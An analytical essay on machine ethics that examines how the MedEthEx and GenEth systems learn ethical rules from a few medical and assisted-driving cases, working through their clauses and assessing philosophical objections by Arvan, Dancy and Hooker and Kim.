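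- How many degrees each duty has. Death and a serious but survivable injury can both get −2 for harm.
- What counts as fully autonomous. A refusal either passes or fails, although understanding and freedom from pressure come in degrees.
- Which actions are on offer. The obvious response to the man who has heard rumours is to tell him that they are untrue and then leave the decision to him. MedEthEx has to treat this either as accepting or as trying again.
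- Which direction each feature points in. Preventing harm always counts in favour of an action, as do benefit and respect for autonomy.

Of these definitions, that of full autonomy affects the rule's recommendations most. The rule recommends accepting any fully autonomous refusal, whatever is at stake, so this judgment decides nine of the 18 cases. It also decides the antibiotic case. Irrational values that are likely to change make a refusal less than fully autonomous, but long-standing religious beliefs apparently do not. If a doctor thought that the patient's beliefs were irrational and might change, accepting the refusal would get +1 instead of +2, and the rule would recommend trying again. Readers can see from the rule that full autonomy matters, but whoever fills in the numbers has already had to decide the hard question of whose beliefs are compatible with it.

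Some of the other choices are easier to defend. The Andersons do not claim that five degrees are always enough, and GenEth can widen its scales and add features when cases require it. The Andersons leave out time and probability because they think these affect a feature's value at a given moment but are not features themselves. They would leave them to the part of the system that works out the current values.

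### Who decides what a feature means?

Marcus Arvan argues in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* (2023) that the three usual ways of giving a machine the meanings of moral terms all fail.

Designers can give the terms strict definitions. For example, Kant's principle says we must treat people as ends and never merely as means, and designers could interpret this as a ban on starting physical force. A machine that followed this definition could not drag someone off an unsafe bridge. Designers could add an exception for such cases, but people disagree about which exceptions are justified.

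Designers can instead let the machine choose between interpretations. People often do this, sometimes to excuse terrible behaviour. Arvan's example is VIKI, the computer in the film *I, Robot*, which interprets a law against letting humans come to harm as a reason to enslave them for their own protection. Some flexibility is desirable, but there is no agreement about how much.

Finally, the machine can learn the meanings from human behaviour. It may then also learn our faults, and what it has learned will be hard to predict. Arvan mentions a Microsoft chatbot that learned to produce racist and genocidal language in less than a day.

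Arvan applies this to GenEth's driving example, in which an automated system must decide whether to take control from a driver who is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something. The features are preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. Arvan doubts that "staying in lane" is something to maximise, because drivers sometimes leave their lane on purpose, with nobody around, to check whether something is wrong with the car. He has done so himself and sees nothing obviously unethical about it.

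Two of GenEth's training cases support Arvan's point. The system should not take over when a driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, but it should when a driver has been weaving in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. Arvan's driver would probably get the same numbers as the weaving driver, so GenEth would take control.

Anderson and Anderson reply that if two cases have the same features to the same degree, the right action cannot differ between them. So if ethicists are sure that the system should stop the weaving driver and leave Arvan alone, the description must be missing a feature, or its degrees are too coarse. Arvan's objection then becomes a new training case. This is a good answer to the charge that the list is wrong, but the missing feature is presumably the driver's purpose, which a car cannot easily detect.

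In Arvan's main example, two families who are close friends are driving side by side on a motorway. The car ahead of one family brakes, their driver brakes too, and a distracted driver behind them is about to cause a ten-car pile-up that may kill six people. A system using GenEth's principle could prevent this by steering the family's car into their friends' car, which would kill three children, and Arvan thinks it almost certainly would. He expects many people to be horrified, partly because the principle gives no weight to friendship or to the distracted driver's negligence.

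The outcome depends on duty values that Arvan does not supply. In this example, the worst harm value on GenEth's scale is −2, and an ethicist might well give both crashes −2 for harm and −2 for collision. Staying in lane then favours leaving the driver alone, and so does the published principle. If the ethicist gives the pile-up a worse value than the other crash, the principle ranks each action above the other. Doing better on harm is enough to prefer taking control, and doing better on staying in lane is enough to prefer leaving the driver alone. This contradiction is a problem, but it does not make the principle the ruthless calculator that Arvan describes. He is right that friendship and negligence are not on the list.

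MedEthEx partly escapes Arvan's trilemma because it applies a strict rule to duty values that come from a doctor's answers, and the doctor can use ordinary judgment about what counts as "some harm". An autonomous machine has no doctor to ask at each step. Arvan proposes building machines that imagine possible futures and try to stay within the range of interpretations that the moral community currently accepts, a range that is always changing and partly vague. That might produce better behaviour, but nobody could write down exactly what the rule's terms meant.

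### Features that change direction

MedEthEx's thresholds are all minimums, so doing better on a duty can never make an action less preferable. Particularists such as Jonathan Dancy object to this fixed direction. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Dancy distinguishes absolute principles, on which every breach of a promise is wrong, from contributory ones, on which breaking a promise counts against an action but other features may count in its favour. Ross's duties are contributory, and so are MedEthEx's. Dancy rejects both kinds of principle because he thinks a feature that counts in favour of one action may count against another. The pleasure an action would bring is usually a reason to do it, but if a child squishes worms for fun, his pleasure makes the action worse.

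In medicine, too, prolonging life is usually a benefit, but extra months may count against a treatment if nothing can relieve the patient's pain. Anderson and colleagues define benefit as improved quality of life, but they also count the chemotherapy patient's chance of a longer life as a benefit. That seems right in his case because the extra months would be relatively free of pain. A generalist can reply that a feature whose direction changes is probably standing in for a more basic one, such as suffering, that always counts the same way.

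The feature "staying in lane" is easy for a machine to measure, but staying in lane is sometimes the wrong choice. "Harm" may always count against an action, but someone has to judge what is harmful. The more consistently a feature counts for or against an action, the more moral judgment tends to go into assigning its value, and a reader of the rule cannot see that judgment.

Even the autonomy score is open to doubt. MedEthEx gives +1 for accepting a refusal that is not fully autonomous, such as the one by the man with the facial growth. A particularist could say that accepting a decision caused by depression does not respect his autonomy at all, and may even amount to abandoning him.

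In *Particular Reasons*, Berker (2007) distinguishes two things that particularists say nobody can spell out in finite terms: when a feature gives a reason for or against an action, and how the reasons in a situation combine. The Andersons need a finite account of both, and they use their scales for the first and their learned rule for the second. Particularists could be right about one of these and wrong about the other.

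Cullity, in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, a symposium with Richard Holton, defends a weak particularism on which some features count for an act in one case and against it in another, while others always count the same way. If he is right, designers should look for features that always count the same way, and harm seems a good candidate. Dancy also distinguishes reasons from conditions that cancel, strengthen or weaken them. Hooker thinks this distinction is unnecessary and argues that, even if it is sound, it does not entail particularism. On MedEthEx's autonomy scale, for example, false information weakens the reason to accept a refusal from +2 to +1 without reversing it, and a fixed scale can record that.

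When a feature changes direction, the designers can split it. Innocent pleasure and pleasure in cruelty could be separate features, and the driver's purpose could separate Arvan from the weaving driver. A particularist will expect this splitting never to end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives perhaps the strongest defensible version of particularism, that there may be some moral principles but good moral judgment does not depend on them. Ridge and McKeever (2006), in *Principled Ethics*, defend the opposite attitude, which they call "generalism as a regulative ideal". Roughly, we should keep looking for principles even without a guarantee of finding a complete set.

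This dispute is far from settled for a general theory of morality. For one type of dilemma, the practical question is how soon the list of features stops growing. With 18 cases, three features were enough to reproduce the verdicts, and no feature had to change direction. But four verdicts about refused treatment are little evidence that other dilemmas will be as easy to describe.

Even with a short list of features, someone has to supply the values. EthEl, the robot that reminds patients to take their medication, gets its values from estimates that an overseer, probably a doctor, enters beforehand: how much harm missing a dose could do, how much good the drug does, and how long each takes to be felt or lost. The robot then raises the values for reminding as the hours pass. It does this arithmetic alone, but it relies on the overseer to judge whether the harm would be "some" or "considerable".

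## Inducing a rule from four medical cases

MedEthEx's learner starts with four cases in which a patient refuses treatment: the antibiotic, the false rumour, the chemotherapy and the facial growth. From their numbers and verdicts, it has to work out when the relation supersedes(Action1, Action2) holds, that is, when Action1 is ethically preferable to Action2.

In the antibiotic case, for instance, supersedes(Accept, Try Again) is true and supersedes(Try Again, Accept) is false. Each verdict therefore gives the program one positive and one negative example, so the four cases yield eight examples. The table lists the differentials in the order harm, benefit, autonomy.

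| Case | Verdict | Positive case | Negative case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | Accept | (−4, −4, 3) | (4, 4, −3) |
| False rumour | Accept | (0, −2, 2) | (0, 2, −2) |
| Chemotherapy | Try again | (2, 2, −2) | (−2, −2, 2) |
| Facial growth | Try again | (0, 4, −2) | (0, −4, 2) |

The program could not learn anything useful without the negative cases, because the rule that every action supersedes every other covers all four positive cases, and only the negative cases contradict it.

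### Building the clauses

A learned rule consists of one or more clauses. In MedEthEx, each clause sets a minimum for each of the three differentials, and it holds if all three differentials reach their minimums. The first action is preferable if at least one clause holds.

The program begins with every minimum at −4, the lowest possible differential, so that every action supersedes every other. For each positive case, it then raises the minimums as little as it can until no negative case meets them all. Anderson and colleagues describe the program as greedily occupying the space around a training case, as long as that space contains no negative case.

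Anyone can reproduce their published clauses by hand. The false-rumour case has the differentials (0, −2, 2), and its clause has to keep out four negative cases:

- The reversed antibiotic case (4, 4, −3) and the reversed false-rumour case (0, 2, −2) do better on harm or benefit, and no worse on either, so only a minimum for autonomy can exclude them. The lowest one that excludes both is −1.
- The reversed chemotherapy case (−2, −2, 2) differs only on harm. The lowest minimum for harm that excludes it is −1.
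- The reversed facial-growth case (0, −4, 2) differs only on benefit. The lowest minimum for benefit that excludes it is −3.

So the clause for the false rumour has the minimums −1, −3 and −1.

For the chemotherapy case (2, 2, −2), the autonomy minimum has to rise to −2 to exclude the reversed antibiotic case. The reversed false-rumour case has the same benefit and autonomy differentials as the chemotherapy case, so the harm minimum has to rise to 1 to exclude it. These two minimums also exclude the other two negative cases. The program therefore leaves the benefit minimum at −4, which every case reaches.

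Working through the remaining two cases in the same way gives the other published clauses. The table adds a short name for each.

| Clause | Learned from | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | Antibiotic | Δ ≥ −4 | Δ ≥ −4 | Δ ≥ 3 |
| Low stakes | False rumour | Δ ≥ −1 | Δ ≥ −3 | Δ ≥ −1 |
| Harm | Chemotherapy | Δ ≥ 1 | Δ ≥ −4 | Δ ≥ −2 |
| Benefit | Facial growth | Δ ≥ −4 | Δ ≥ 3 | Δ ≥ −2 |

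### The rule in words

The harm clause and the benefit clause describe when a doctor should try again. If "try again" is the first action, its autonomy differential is −3 when the refusal is fully autonomous and −2 when it is not, so only refusals that are not fully autonomous meet the minimum of −2. Any harm meets the harm minimum of 1, because some harm gives a differential of 2 and severe harm gives 4. Only a large benefit, which gives a differential of 4, meets the benefit minimum of 3.

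Under this rule, a health-care worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would involve any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. Under the other two clauses, the worker should accept a refusal if it is fully autonomous, or if no harm and at most some benefit is at stake.

Anderson and Anderson give a milder version of the antibiotic case that was not among the four training cases. A patient refuses an antibiotic because his religious beliefs forbid medication, and he understands the consequences. The antibiotic would probably prevent complications, but they are unlikely to be severe. Accepting his decision scores −1 for harm, −1 for benefit and +2 for autonomy, while trying again to change his mind scores +1, +1 and −1.

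The differentials for accepting are (−2, −2, 3), so the full-autonomy clause holds. The differentials for trying again are (2, 2, −3), and no clause holds, because all four require an autonomy differential of at least −2. The rule therefore recommends accepting, and Anderson and Anderson think medical ethicists would too. If the same man refused because someone had misled him about antibiotics, the differentials for trying again would be (2, 2, −2). The harm clause would then hold, and the rule would recommend trying again.

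Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, think this treatment of autonomy works only in simple cases like these, where the patient is the only person who stands to benefit. (J. N. Hooker is not the Hooker who criticises Dancy.) They imagine a company that gives false testimony against a manager and sends her to prison, in order to satisfy the media and raise its share price. If ten thousand stockholders benefit, they argue, the violation of her autonomy would have to count as −10,001 to outweigh their gains, but only −2 if there were one stockholder. They see no reason for the value of her autonomy to depend on how many people would gain from violating it.

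This objection assumes that the learned rule adds the values of different duties together, which it does not. MedEthEx's scales limit the benefit to 2 however many people share it, and the full-autonomy clause protects the manager whatever the benefit is. But Hooker and Kim are right that the evidence comes from a special case. The full-autonomy clause rests on one verdict about a man whose refusal is described as a danger only to himself. The clause would also recommend accepting a fully autonomous refusal from a patient with a dangerous infectious disease, because the scales record harm to the patient but not to others.

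### Which clause covers which case

The next table shows the rule's recommendation for all 18 cases and the clause responsible. Bold type marks the four training cases.

| Harm at stake | Not fully autonomous: no benefit | Not fully autonomous: some benefit | Not fully autonomous: large benefit | Fully autonomous: any level of benefit (3 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Accept (low stakes) | **Accept (low stakes)** | **Try again (benefit)** | Accept (full autonomy) |
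| Some | Try again (harm) | **Try again (harm)** | Try again (harm) | Accept (full autonomy) |
| Severe | Try again (harm) | Try again (harm) | Try again (harm) | Accept (full autonomy), **including the antibiotic case** |

The full-autonomy clause covers nine cases, the low-stakes clause adds two, the harm clause adds six and the benefit clause adds one. Some cases satisfy two clauses. For example, a refusal that is not fully autonomous satisfies both the harm and benefit clauses when some harm and a large benefit are at stake. The table counts each of these cases under the first clause it satisfies in the published rule.

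None of the 18 cases satisfies a clause when its two actions are swapped, so the rule never recommends both actions in the same case. The rule is complete and consistent for the whole dilemma, not just for the training cases.

### What the four verdicts already settle

Anderson and colleagues emphasise that MedEthEx needed only four cases to produce a principle that covered the other 14, which they take as support for their approach. Anderson and Anderson add that the answers in those 14 cases are correct, and that nobody had stated the principle before, although it was implicit in the ethicists' judgments.

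It is possible to calculate how much of this the program had to learn. Dominance is the assumption that if an action is preferable in one case, it is also preferable in any case where every duty favours it at least as much. Anderson and colleagues call this a commonsense inference, and they note that the full-autonomy clause expresses nothing more. Applied to the published duty values, dominance alone gives the following results:

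- In the antibiotic case, the doctor should accept a fully autonomous refusal even though severe harm and a large benefit are at stake. In the other eight fully autonomous cases there is less to be said for trying again, so the doctor should accept those refusals as well.
- In the false-rumour case, the doctor should accept although some benefit is at stake. The doctor should also accept if no benefit is at stake, which settles one more case.
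- In the chemotherapy case, the doctor should try again because some harm and some benefit are at stake. Raising either level, or both, only strengthens the reasons for trying again, which settles three more cases.
- In the facial-growth case, the doctor should try again because a large benefit is at stake. Adding harm strengthens the reasons for trying again, but the chemotherapy verdict has already settled those cases.

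That makes 12 of the 14. The remaining two are refusals that are not fully autonomous, with no benefit at stake and either some or severe harm. The chemotherapy verdict does not settle them because the lost benefit there was also a reason to try again, and the antibiotic verdict does not because that refusal was fully autonomous.

Three ways of filling these two gaps are compatible with dominance and with all four verdicts. The doctor could try again in both cases, as MedEthEx recommends, try again only if the harm is severe, or accept the patient's decision in both. Few ethicists would choose the third option, since the facial-growth verdict already justifies trying again for a large benefit alone. The first two are both reasonable.

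Dominance would have settled all 14 of the other cases if the ethicist had replaced the chemotherapy case with a refusal that was not fully autonomous, with some harm and no benefit at stake, and had recommended trying again. The program would still have learned the same clauses.

Of the 3,060 ways to choose four cases from 18, this is the only one for which dominance settles the other 14. MedEthEx's training set included three of these four cases. The milder antibiotic case would have settled only three others by dominance, while the severe one settled eight. So it is very important that the training cases lie close to where the verdict changes, and whoever chooses them needs some idea of where that is.

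With only 18 cases, an ethicist could also have filled in the table by hand and worked out the principle from it. A program would save more work on a dilemma with more duties. Ross's seven duties, on the same scale, would give 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, possible sets of differentials. But the more duties there are, the less often one case will be at least as strong as another on all of them. The ethicists would then have to supply more verdicts, or the program would have to guess more often.

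### The preference for short rules

MedEthEx fills the two gaps because of how it searches. A clause sets a minimum for each of three duties, and each minimum has nine possible values, so there are 729 possible clauses. Fourteen of them cover the chemotherapy case and none of the four negative cases. All fourteen have an autonomy minimum of −2 and a harm minimum of 1 or 2, but the benefit minimum can be anything from −4 to 2. The ten with a benefit minimum of 0 or less also cover the two open cases. A rule that used one of the other four would recommend neither action in those cases.

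Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that other sets of clauses would also fit the cases. They say theirs reflects their program's bias towards constraining as few duty differentials as possible, and that the space a clause occupies can be "somewhat speculative". They argue that the program may treat a region as positive if it contains no known negative case, and will change the clause if it finds one. For example, if an ethicist had said that the doctor should accept when only some harm is at stake, the program would have raised the benefit minimum in the harm clause from −4 to 1.

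Every machine-learning method needs an inductive bias that limits the rules it will consider, as Cropper and Dumančić explain, so a bias of this kind is not in itself a defect. They call a bias that restricts the form of a rule a language bias. MedEthEx has one because its clauses contain only minimums, which guarantees dominance. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, review the argument that no learner can go beyond its training data without favouring some conclusions over others. They think it is more useful to ask whether a particular bias is good for its purpose.

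MedEthEx's preference for few conditions is also common in ILP. *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025), for example, defines the best rule as the one that misclassifies the fewest training examples, with ties going to the rule with the fewest literals (roughly, individual conditions). Only eight of the conditions in MedEthEx's rule exclude anything, and no rule made of minimums could fit the four verdicts with fewer. A learner that used the 2025 paper's standard and the same kind of clause would also leave benefit out of the harm clause.

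Still, a rule's shortness is not a moral reason, so it can't settle whether a small harm justifies another attempt to change a patient's mind. We have to judge the two open cases on their merits.

The case of severe harm is easy to judge. Suppose a patient who feels well refuses a drug that would probably prevent a stroke, because he has heard it is poison. The drug will not improve his life as it is now, but nearly everyone would want his doctor to talk to him again.

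The case of some harm is harder. Suppose a patient has heard untrue rumours about a vaccine and refuses it, although it would probably spare her a few days of mild illness. The rule recommends trying again. But if she already had the illness and refused a medicine for the symptoms, the rule would recommend accepting her refusal, as in the false-rumour case. Either treatment might spare her about the same amount of discomfort. An ethicist who thinks the two cases are alike would have to reject one of the recommendations or record the discomfort in the same column both times.

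Anderson and Anderson say the rule is right in all 14 cases, so they presumably accept its answer in this one. Their approval is then the only evidence for that answer, because the training verdicts are compatible with the opposite answer.

### Harm, benefit and Ross

Anderson and colleagues say the rule supports Ross's view that failing in the duty not to harm is worse than failing in the duty to do good. The rule does treat the two duties differently, because any harm is enough to justify challenging a refusal that is not fully autonomous, but a lost benefit has to be severe.

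This asymmetry depends on the harder of the two open cases, in which only some harm is at stake. The false-rumour verdict shows that losing some benefit is not enough on its own to justify trying again, but the training set has no matching case for harm. If the ethicists had recommended accepting in that case and trying again when the harm was severe, the completed table would treat harm and benefit alike. Some of either would not be enough, but some of both or a severe amount of either would be. The support for Ross's view over the view that the two duties have equal weight therefore comes from the program's preference for fewer conditions and the Andersons' later endorsement of the result, not from the four verdicts.

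The dilemma also never requires a choice between preventing harm and providing a benefit. In all 18 cases, each of these aims either favours trying again or is not at stake. The rule allows only an indirect comparison between them, based on how much of each it takes to outweigh respect for autonomy. This is a legitimate way to compare two weights, but it doesn't directly show what to do when preventing harm means giving up a benefit.

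The published clauses give contradictory answers to some conflicts of this kind. Suppose a treatment would greatly improve a patient's life but would probably do some harm, and the patient leaves the choice to the doctor. If withholding the treatment has a harm differential of 2, a benefit differential of −4 and an autonomy differential of 0, the harm clause makes withholding preferable and the benefit clause makes treating preferable. If the benefit were smaller, with a differential of −2, no clause would favour treating and the rule would recommend withholding, which agrees with Ross. But the rule was induced without any ethicist's verdict about such a conflict.

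This problem, in which each action supersedes the other, occurs at 151 of the 729 points in the grid of possible differentials. All of them lie outside the original dilemma, so they do not affect MedEthEx's advice on refused treatment. They matter because Anderson and colleagues planned to test whether the principle works in other dilemmas involving the same three duties.

There is also a question about what Ross meant. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, describes nonmaleficence as a duty not to injure others and calls it "prima facie more binding" than beneficence. He gives two examples, and in both the agent does the harm. He says we should not in general think it justifiable to kill one person to keep another alive, or to steal from one person to give alms to another.

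When a doctor accepts a patient's refusal of treatment, the illness does the harm and the doctor only fails to prevent it. MedEthEx records this failure as a violation of nonmaleficence. But preventing an illness would seem to belong under beneficence, which Ross bases on the fact that we can improve other people's condition. Anderson and Anderson (2009) describe Ross's insight as the view that causing or allowing harm is worse than not helping. They added allowing harm, which is the only kind of harm in this dilemma. The rule therefore compares letting a patient get worse with not making them better, both of which are ways of failing to help.

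Ross gave priority to not harming, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought this priority could give way when the good very substantially outweighs the evil. Testing that view would require dilemmas in which an agent can do good only by injuring someone, with the good ranging from slight to very large. Ethicists would also have to agree about enough of these dilemmas to train a program.

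## Adding features as new cases arrive

Anderson and colleagues fixed MedEthEx's duties and scales before giving it any cases. In 2009 Anderson and Anderson said they wanted to lift both restrictions. They would start by assuming only that every ethical dilemma involves satisfying or violating at least one duty, which they considered no more than a commitment to ethics. If one duty turned out to be enough, it would be absolute, but if several were needed, they would be prima facie duties and would require a rule to settle conflicts between them.

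GenEth, which Anderson and Anderson published five years later, carries out this plan. It starts without any duties or scales. As an ethicist enters cases one at a time, the program extends its list of duties and relearns its rule. In their 2015 paper, they explain that they leave the features, degrees and duties open "to minimize bias".

### From features to duties

GenEth fixes in advance only the form in which it stores cases and principles, and most of that form comes from MedEthEx. An action is a list of duty values, a case is a list of differentials between two actions' duty values, and a principle is a set of clauses that give minimums for those differentials.

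In GenEth, Anderson and Anderson also give each feature of an action a whole number, which records how far the action has the feature (positive) or lacks it (negative). Each feature has a matching duty to maximise or minimise it. The duty's value is the feature's number if the duty is to maximise, and the negative of that number if the duty is to minimise, so an action with 2 for harm gets −2 for the duty to minimise harm.

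MedEthEx's designers decided in advance that preventing harm counts in favour of an action. GenEth instead infers from the verdict whether a feature counts for or against an action. It infers a duty to maximise a feature if the preferred action has it or the rejected action lacks it, and a duty to minimise the feature if the preferred action lacks it or the rejected action has it.

Inferring a duty from a new feature only works when the feature was a reason for the verdict. In one of GenEth's driving cases, the system should let a driver speed to get a passenger to hospital. The preferred action breaks the speed limit and the rejected one doesn't, so the stated method would produce a duty to break speed limits. Anderson and Anderson instead list a duty to keep to the limit, without explaining the difference. Presumably the ethicist corrected it, since GenEth displays each case's features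 and duties for confirmation.

If nobody had corrected the mistake, a later case would have exposed it, in which the system should take control from a driver who is speeding greatly for no good reason. With the duty reversed, taking control does worse than leaving the driver alone on both duties involved. No set of minimums can then make taking control preferable, because any clause that admits the worse action also admits the better one.

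### Six driving cases

Anderson and Anderson used GenEth to produce principles for medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. In the driving example, which they work through in detail, the automated system must either take control or leave the driver alone.

The table lists duty values in the order collision, lane, autonomy, speed, harm. All five are duties to maximise, so "collision" and "harm" mean preventing collisions and preventing harm, and a higher number is always better.

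| Case | Take control | Leave alone | Verdict | Differentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. There is an object ahead, and the driver moves into a clear lane | (1, −1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | Leave | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| 2. The driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | Take | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |
| 3. The driver is speeding to take a passenger to hospital | (0, 0, −1, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 1, −1, 1) | Leave | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) |
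| 4. The driver, alone in the car, starts to brake for a bale of hay and can't change lanes, and a vehicle close behind will hit the car if it brakes suddenly | (−1, 0, −1, 0, 2) | (−2, 0, 1, 0, −2) | Take | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) |
| 5. The driver is greatly exceeding the limit for no apparent reason | (0, 0, −1, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 1, −2, 0) | Take | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) |
| 6. The car is about to hit a person, and the driver can't change lanes and has not begun to brake | (0, 0, −1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0, −1) | Take | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) |

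The verdicts are easy to accept, but some of the numbers are odd. Leaving the driver alone gets −2 for harm in case 4, where the likely victim is a driver whose car is hit from behind, but only −1 in case 6, where the likely victim is a pedestrian. This doesn't affect the rule GenEth learned, because its thresholds treat the two values alike. But a system that used these numbers to choose between the two accidents would prefer to hit the pedestrian.

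### Raising the minimums

Case 1 has three features (collision, lane and autonomy) with values from −1 to 1, so the differentials can range from −2 to 2. As in MedEthEx, the program starts with every minimum at its lowest value, here −2. The only negative case so far is case 1 reversed, (0, 0, −2). Raising the autonomy minimum to −1 excludes this negative case and keeps the positive one, so the first rule is Δautonomy ≥ −1.

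Case 2 adds the positive case (0, 2, −2) and the negative case (0, −2, 2). The program does not amend its old rule but starts again with all the minimums at −2. It then does the following:

1. It raises the autonomy minimum to −1 to exclude the reversed case 1, as before.
2. It raises the lane minimum to −1 to exclude the reversed case 2, which does well on autonomy but badly on staying in lane.
3. This clause covers case 1 but has lost case 2, whose autonomy differential is −2. The program sets case 1 aside and starts a second clause.
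4. In the second clause it raises the lane minimum to 1. That covers case 2 and excludes both negative cases.

Case 3 brings two new features, speed and harm. The rule stays the same because its first clause already covers the case.

In case 4, the ethicist widens the collision and harm scales to −2 through 2. The old rule gets this case wrong because its first clause selects leaving the driver alone, which does better on autonomy and equally well on lane-keeping but leads to serious harm. The program adds a minimum harm differential of −3 to that clause, which excludes the reversed case 4, where the differential is −4. It also adds a third clause to cover case 4 itself.

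| Cases entered | Rule: the first action is preferable if |
|---|---|
| 1 | Δautonomy ≥ −1 |
| 1–2 and 1–3 | (Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1) or Δlane ≥ 1 |
| 1–4 | Δlane ≥ 1, or (Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1 and Δharm ≥ −3), or Δcollision ≥ 1 |

After all six cases, the rule has five clauses. The next table gives each a short name and lists the cases it covers.

| Clause | Conditions | Cases covered |
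|---|---|---|
| Lane | Δlane ≥ 1 | 2 |
| Collision | Δcollision ≥ 1 | 4 |
| Harm | Δharm ≥ 1 | 3, 4, 6 |
| Speed | Δspeed ≥ 1 and Δharm ≥ −1 | 5 |
| Autonomy | Δlane, Δautonomy, Δspeed and Δharm all ≥ −1 | 1 |

(Anderson and Anderson's text assigns case 1 to the speed clause and case 5 to the autonomy clause, but the numbers show that it is the other way round.)

In their summary of the rule, staying in lane is important, the system should avoid collisions and harm to people, and it should prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life. This sounds more balanced than the rule itself, in which any one of the first three clauses is sufficient on its own, whatever the action does to the other duties. They add that a rule learned from so few cases does not cover everything an assisted-driving system might do, and that more cases would probably refine it.

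### Gaps that the six verdicts leave

Anderson and Anderson want a principle that is no more specific than its cases require, but the published rule does not quite meet that standard. The collision clause covers only case 4, which the harm clause also covers, so the rule would fit all six verdicts without the collision clause. That clause still affects new cases, because it recommends taking control to prevent a collision in which nobody would be hurt. None of the six verdicts concerns such a collision.

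The speed clause also applies to cases that the verdicts do not cover. Suppose a driver is mildly exceeding the limit for no special reason, a case that Anderson and Anderson later put to ethicists. If the speed values are 1 and −1, as in the hospital case, taking control has the differentials (0, 0, −2, 2, 0). These satisfy the speed clause, so the rule recommends taking control.

A shorter rule gives the opposite answer and leaves the mildly speeding driver alone. It drops the collision clause, replaces the speed clause with Δspeed ≥ 3, and lowers the speed minimum in the autonomy clause from −1 to −3. It has four clauses and seven conditions instead of five clauses and nine, and it also fits all six verdicts. Both rules fit because the speeding drivers in these cases either have an urgent reason or are going far too fast. GenEth's help system suggests what kind of case might refine the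 principle, and a case of mild speeding would be a good one to enter.

### When two cases clash

The Andersons replied to Arvan that cases with identical descriptions must have the same verdict. This requirement also lets GenEth find faults in the descriptions. Because the program stores cases as numbers, it can detect when two verdicts break the requirement. The ethicist can then add a feature that distinguishes the cases, widen a scale, or reconsider one of the verdicts.

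Suppose the speed scale still runs from −1 to 1, and an ethicist judges that the system should leave a mildly speeding driver alone but take control from one who is going far too fast. With autonomy listed first and speed second, the first positive case is (2, −2) and the second is (−2, 2). Swapping the actions in the second case gives the negative case (2, −2). This is identical to the first positive case, so no rule can fit both verdicts.

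- The ethicist can widen the speed scale and give the fast driver −2 for being left alone and 2 for being stopped. The second positive case becomes (−2, 4), and the program can learn to take control when Δspeed ≥ 3.
- The ethicist can decide that the fast driver is endangering other people and the slower one is not, and add protecting others as a feature. The two cases become (2, −2, 0) and (−2, 2, 2), and the program can learn to take control when the new differential is at least 1.
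- The ethicist can decide that the system should treat both drivers alike, and change one verdict.

The first two repairs lead to different rules. If a driver is going far too fast on an empty road, the system takes control under the rule with the wider scale but not under the rule with the extra feature. The clash shows that something is wrong with the description or the verdicts, but the ethicist has to work out what.

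Anderson and Anderson describe this test only for identical cases, but their learner also cannot fit some cases that differ. Suppose that, on the wider scale, an ethicist would leave the fast driver alone but take control from the mildly speeding one. The positive case for the fast driver is (2, −4). The negative case for the other driver is (2, −2), which does at least as well on both duties, so any clause that admits the first also admits the second. In general, two verdicts conflict if the differentials of their positive cases add up to zero or less on every duty. The test would therefore also reveal strange combinations of verdicts like this one.

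### Who picks the features now?

The contradiction test partly answers the objection that designers pick the features by hand, because a feature can now be justified by the verdict it explains. Deleting the driving features one at a time shows which ones the test would have required. The two actions in case 1 differ only in the driver's autonomy, so nothing distinguishes them without that feature. Without the lane feature, case 2 has the same numbers as the reversed case 1, so the two verdicts clash. The same happens to case 5 without the speed feature and to case 6 without the harm feature. The test would therefore have required four of the five features, but not collision, since the six verdicts do not clash without it.

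In the published example, however, the test is never used. The ethicist supplied three features with case 1, although autonomy alone explains that verdict, and two more with case 3, which the existing rule already covered. The wider scales are also unnecessary, because the six verdicts are consistent on scales from −1 to 1. The ethicist picked these features by hand, much as MedEthEx's designers did, but one case at a time. This is still an improvement, because others can see which case each feature came with and dispute whether it was needed.

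Adding a feature late also raises the question of how to score earlier cases on it. Cases 1 and 2 have zeros for harm, a feature the ethicist introduced with case 3. Zero is reasonable for case 1, but the driver in case 2, who weaves in and out of the lane, is presumably putting somebody at risk. If case 2 had the same harm values as case 6, the harm clause would cover it, and the six verdicts would no longer require a lane feature. Arvan objected that staying in lane is not something to maximise. The ethicist could have met this objection by rescoring case 2 for harm.

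The more serious limitation is that a relevant feature goes unnoticed until two cases clash. Suppose the driver in case 1 is drunk. If the ethicist describes the case only with the five existing features and does not adjust the autonomy values, the numbers stay the same and the rule leaves the driver in control. A clash occurs only if somebody enters this case with the opposite verdict, and a person who thinks of doing that probably already knows drunkenness matters. The test is most useful when people are sure of a verdict but cannot say why. It does not help when all the ethicists overlook the same interest, because their verdicts will agree.

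In the 1980s the computer scientist J. R. Quinlan identified two weaknesses of describing objects by a list of attributes and their values. Every object must have values for the same fixed attributes, and rules can refer only to those attributes, not to relations between them. Anderson and Anderson address the first weakness by letting an ethicist add, rename or delete features at any time. They reply to the second that ethical principles do not seem to need relations between features.

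That reply is less convincing. It often matters whether the person who bears a risk also benefits from it, and separate numbers for harm and benefit do not record that. The ethicist could add "harm to people who do not benefit" as a feature, but would first need a pair of cases that showed the need for it.

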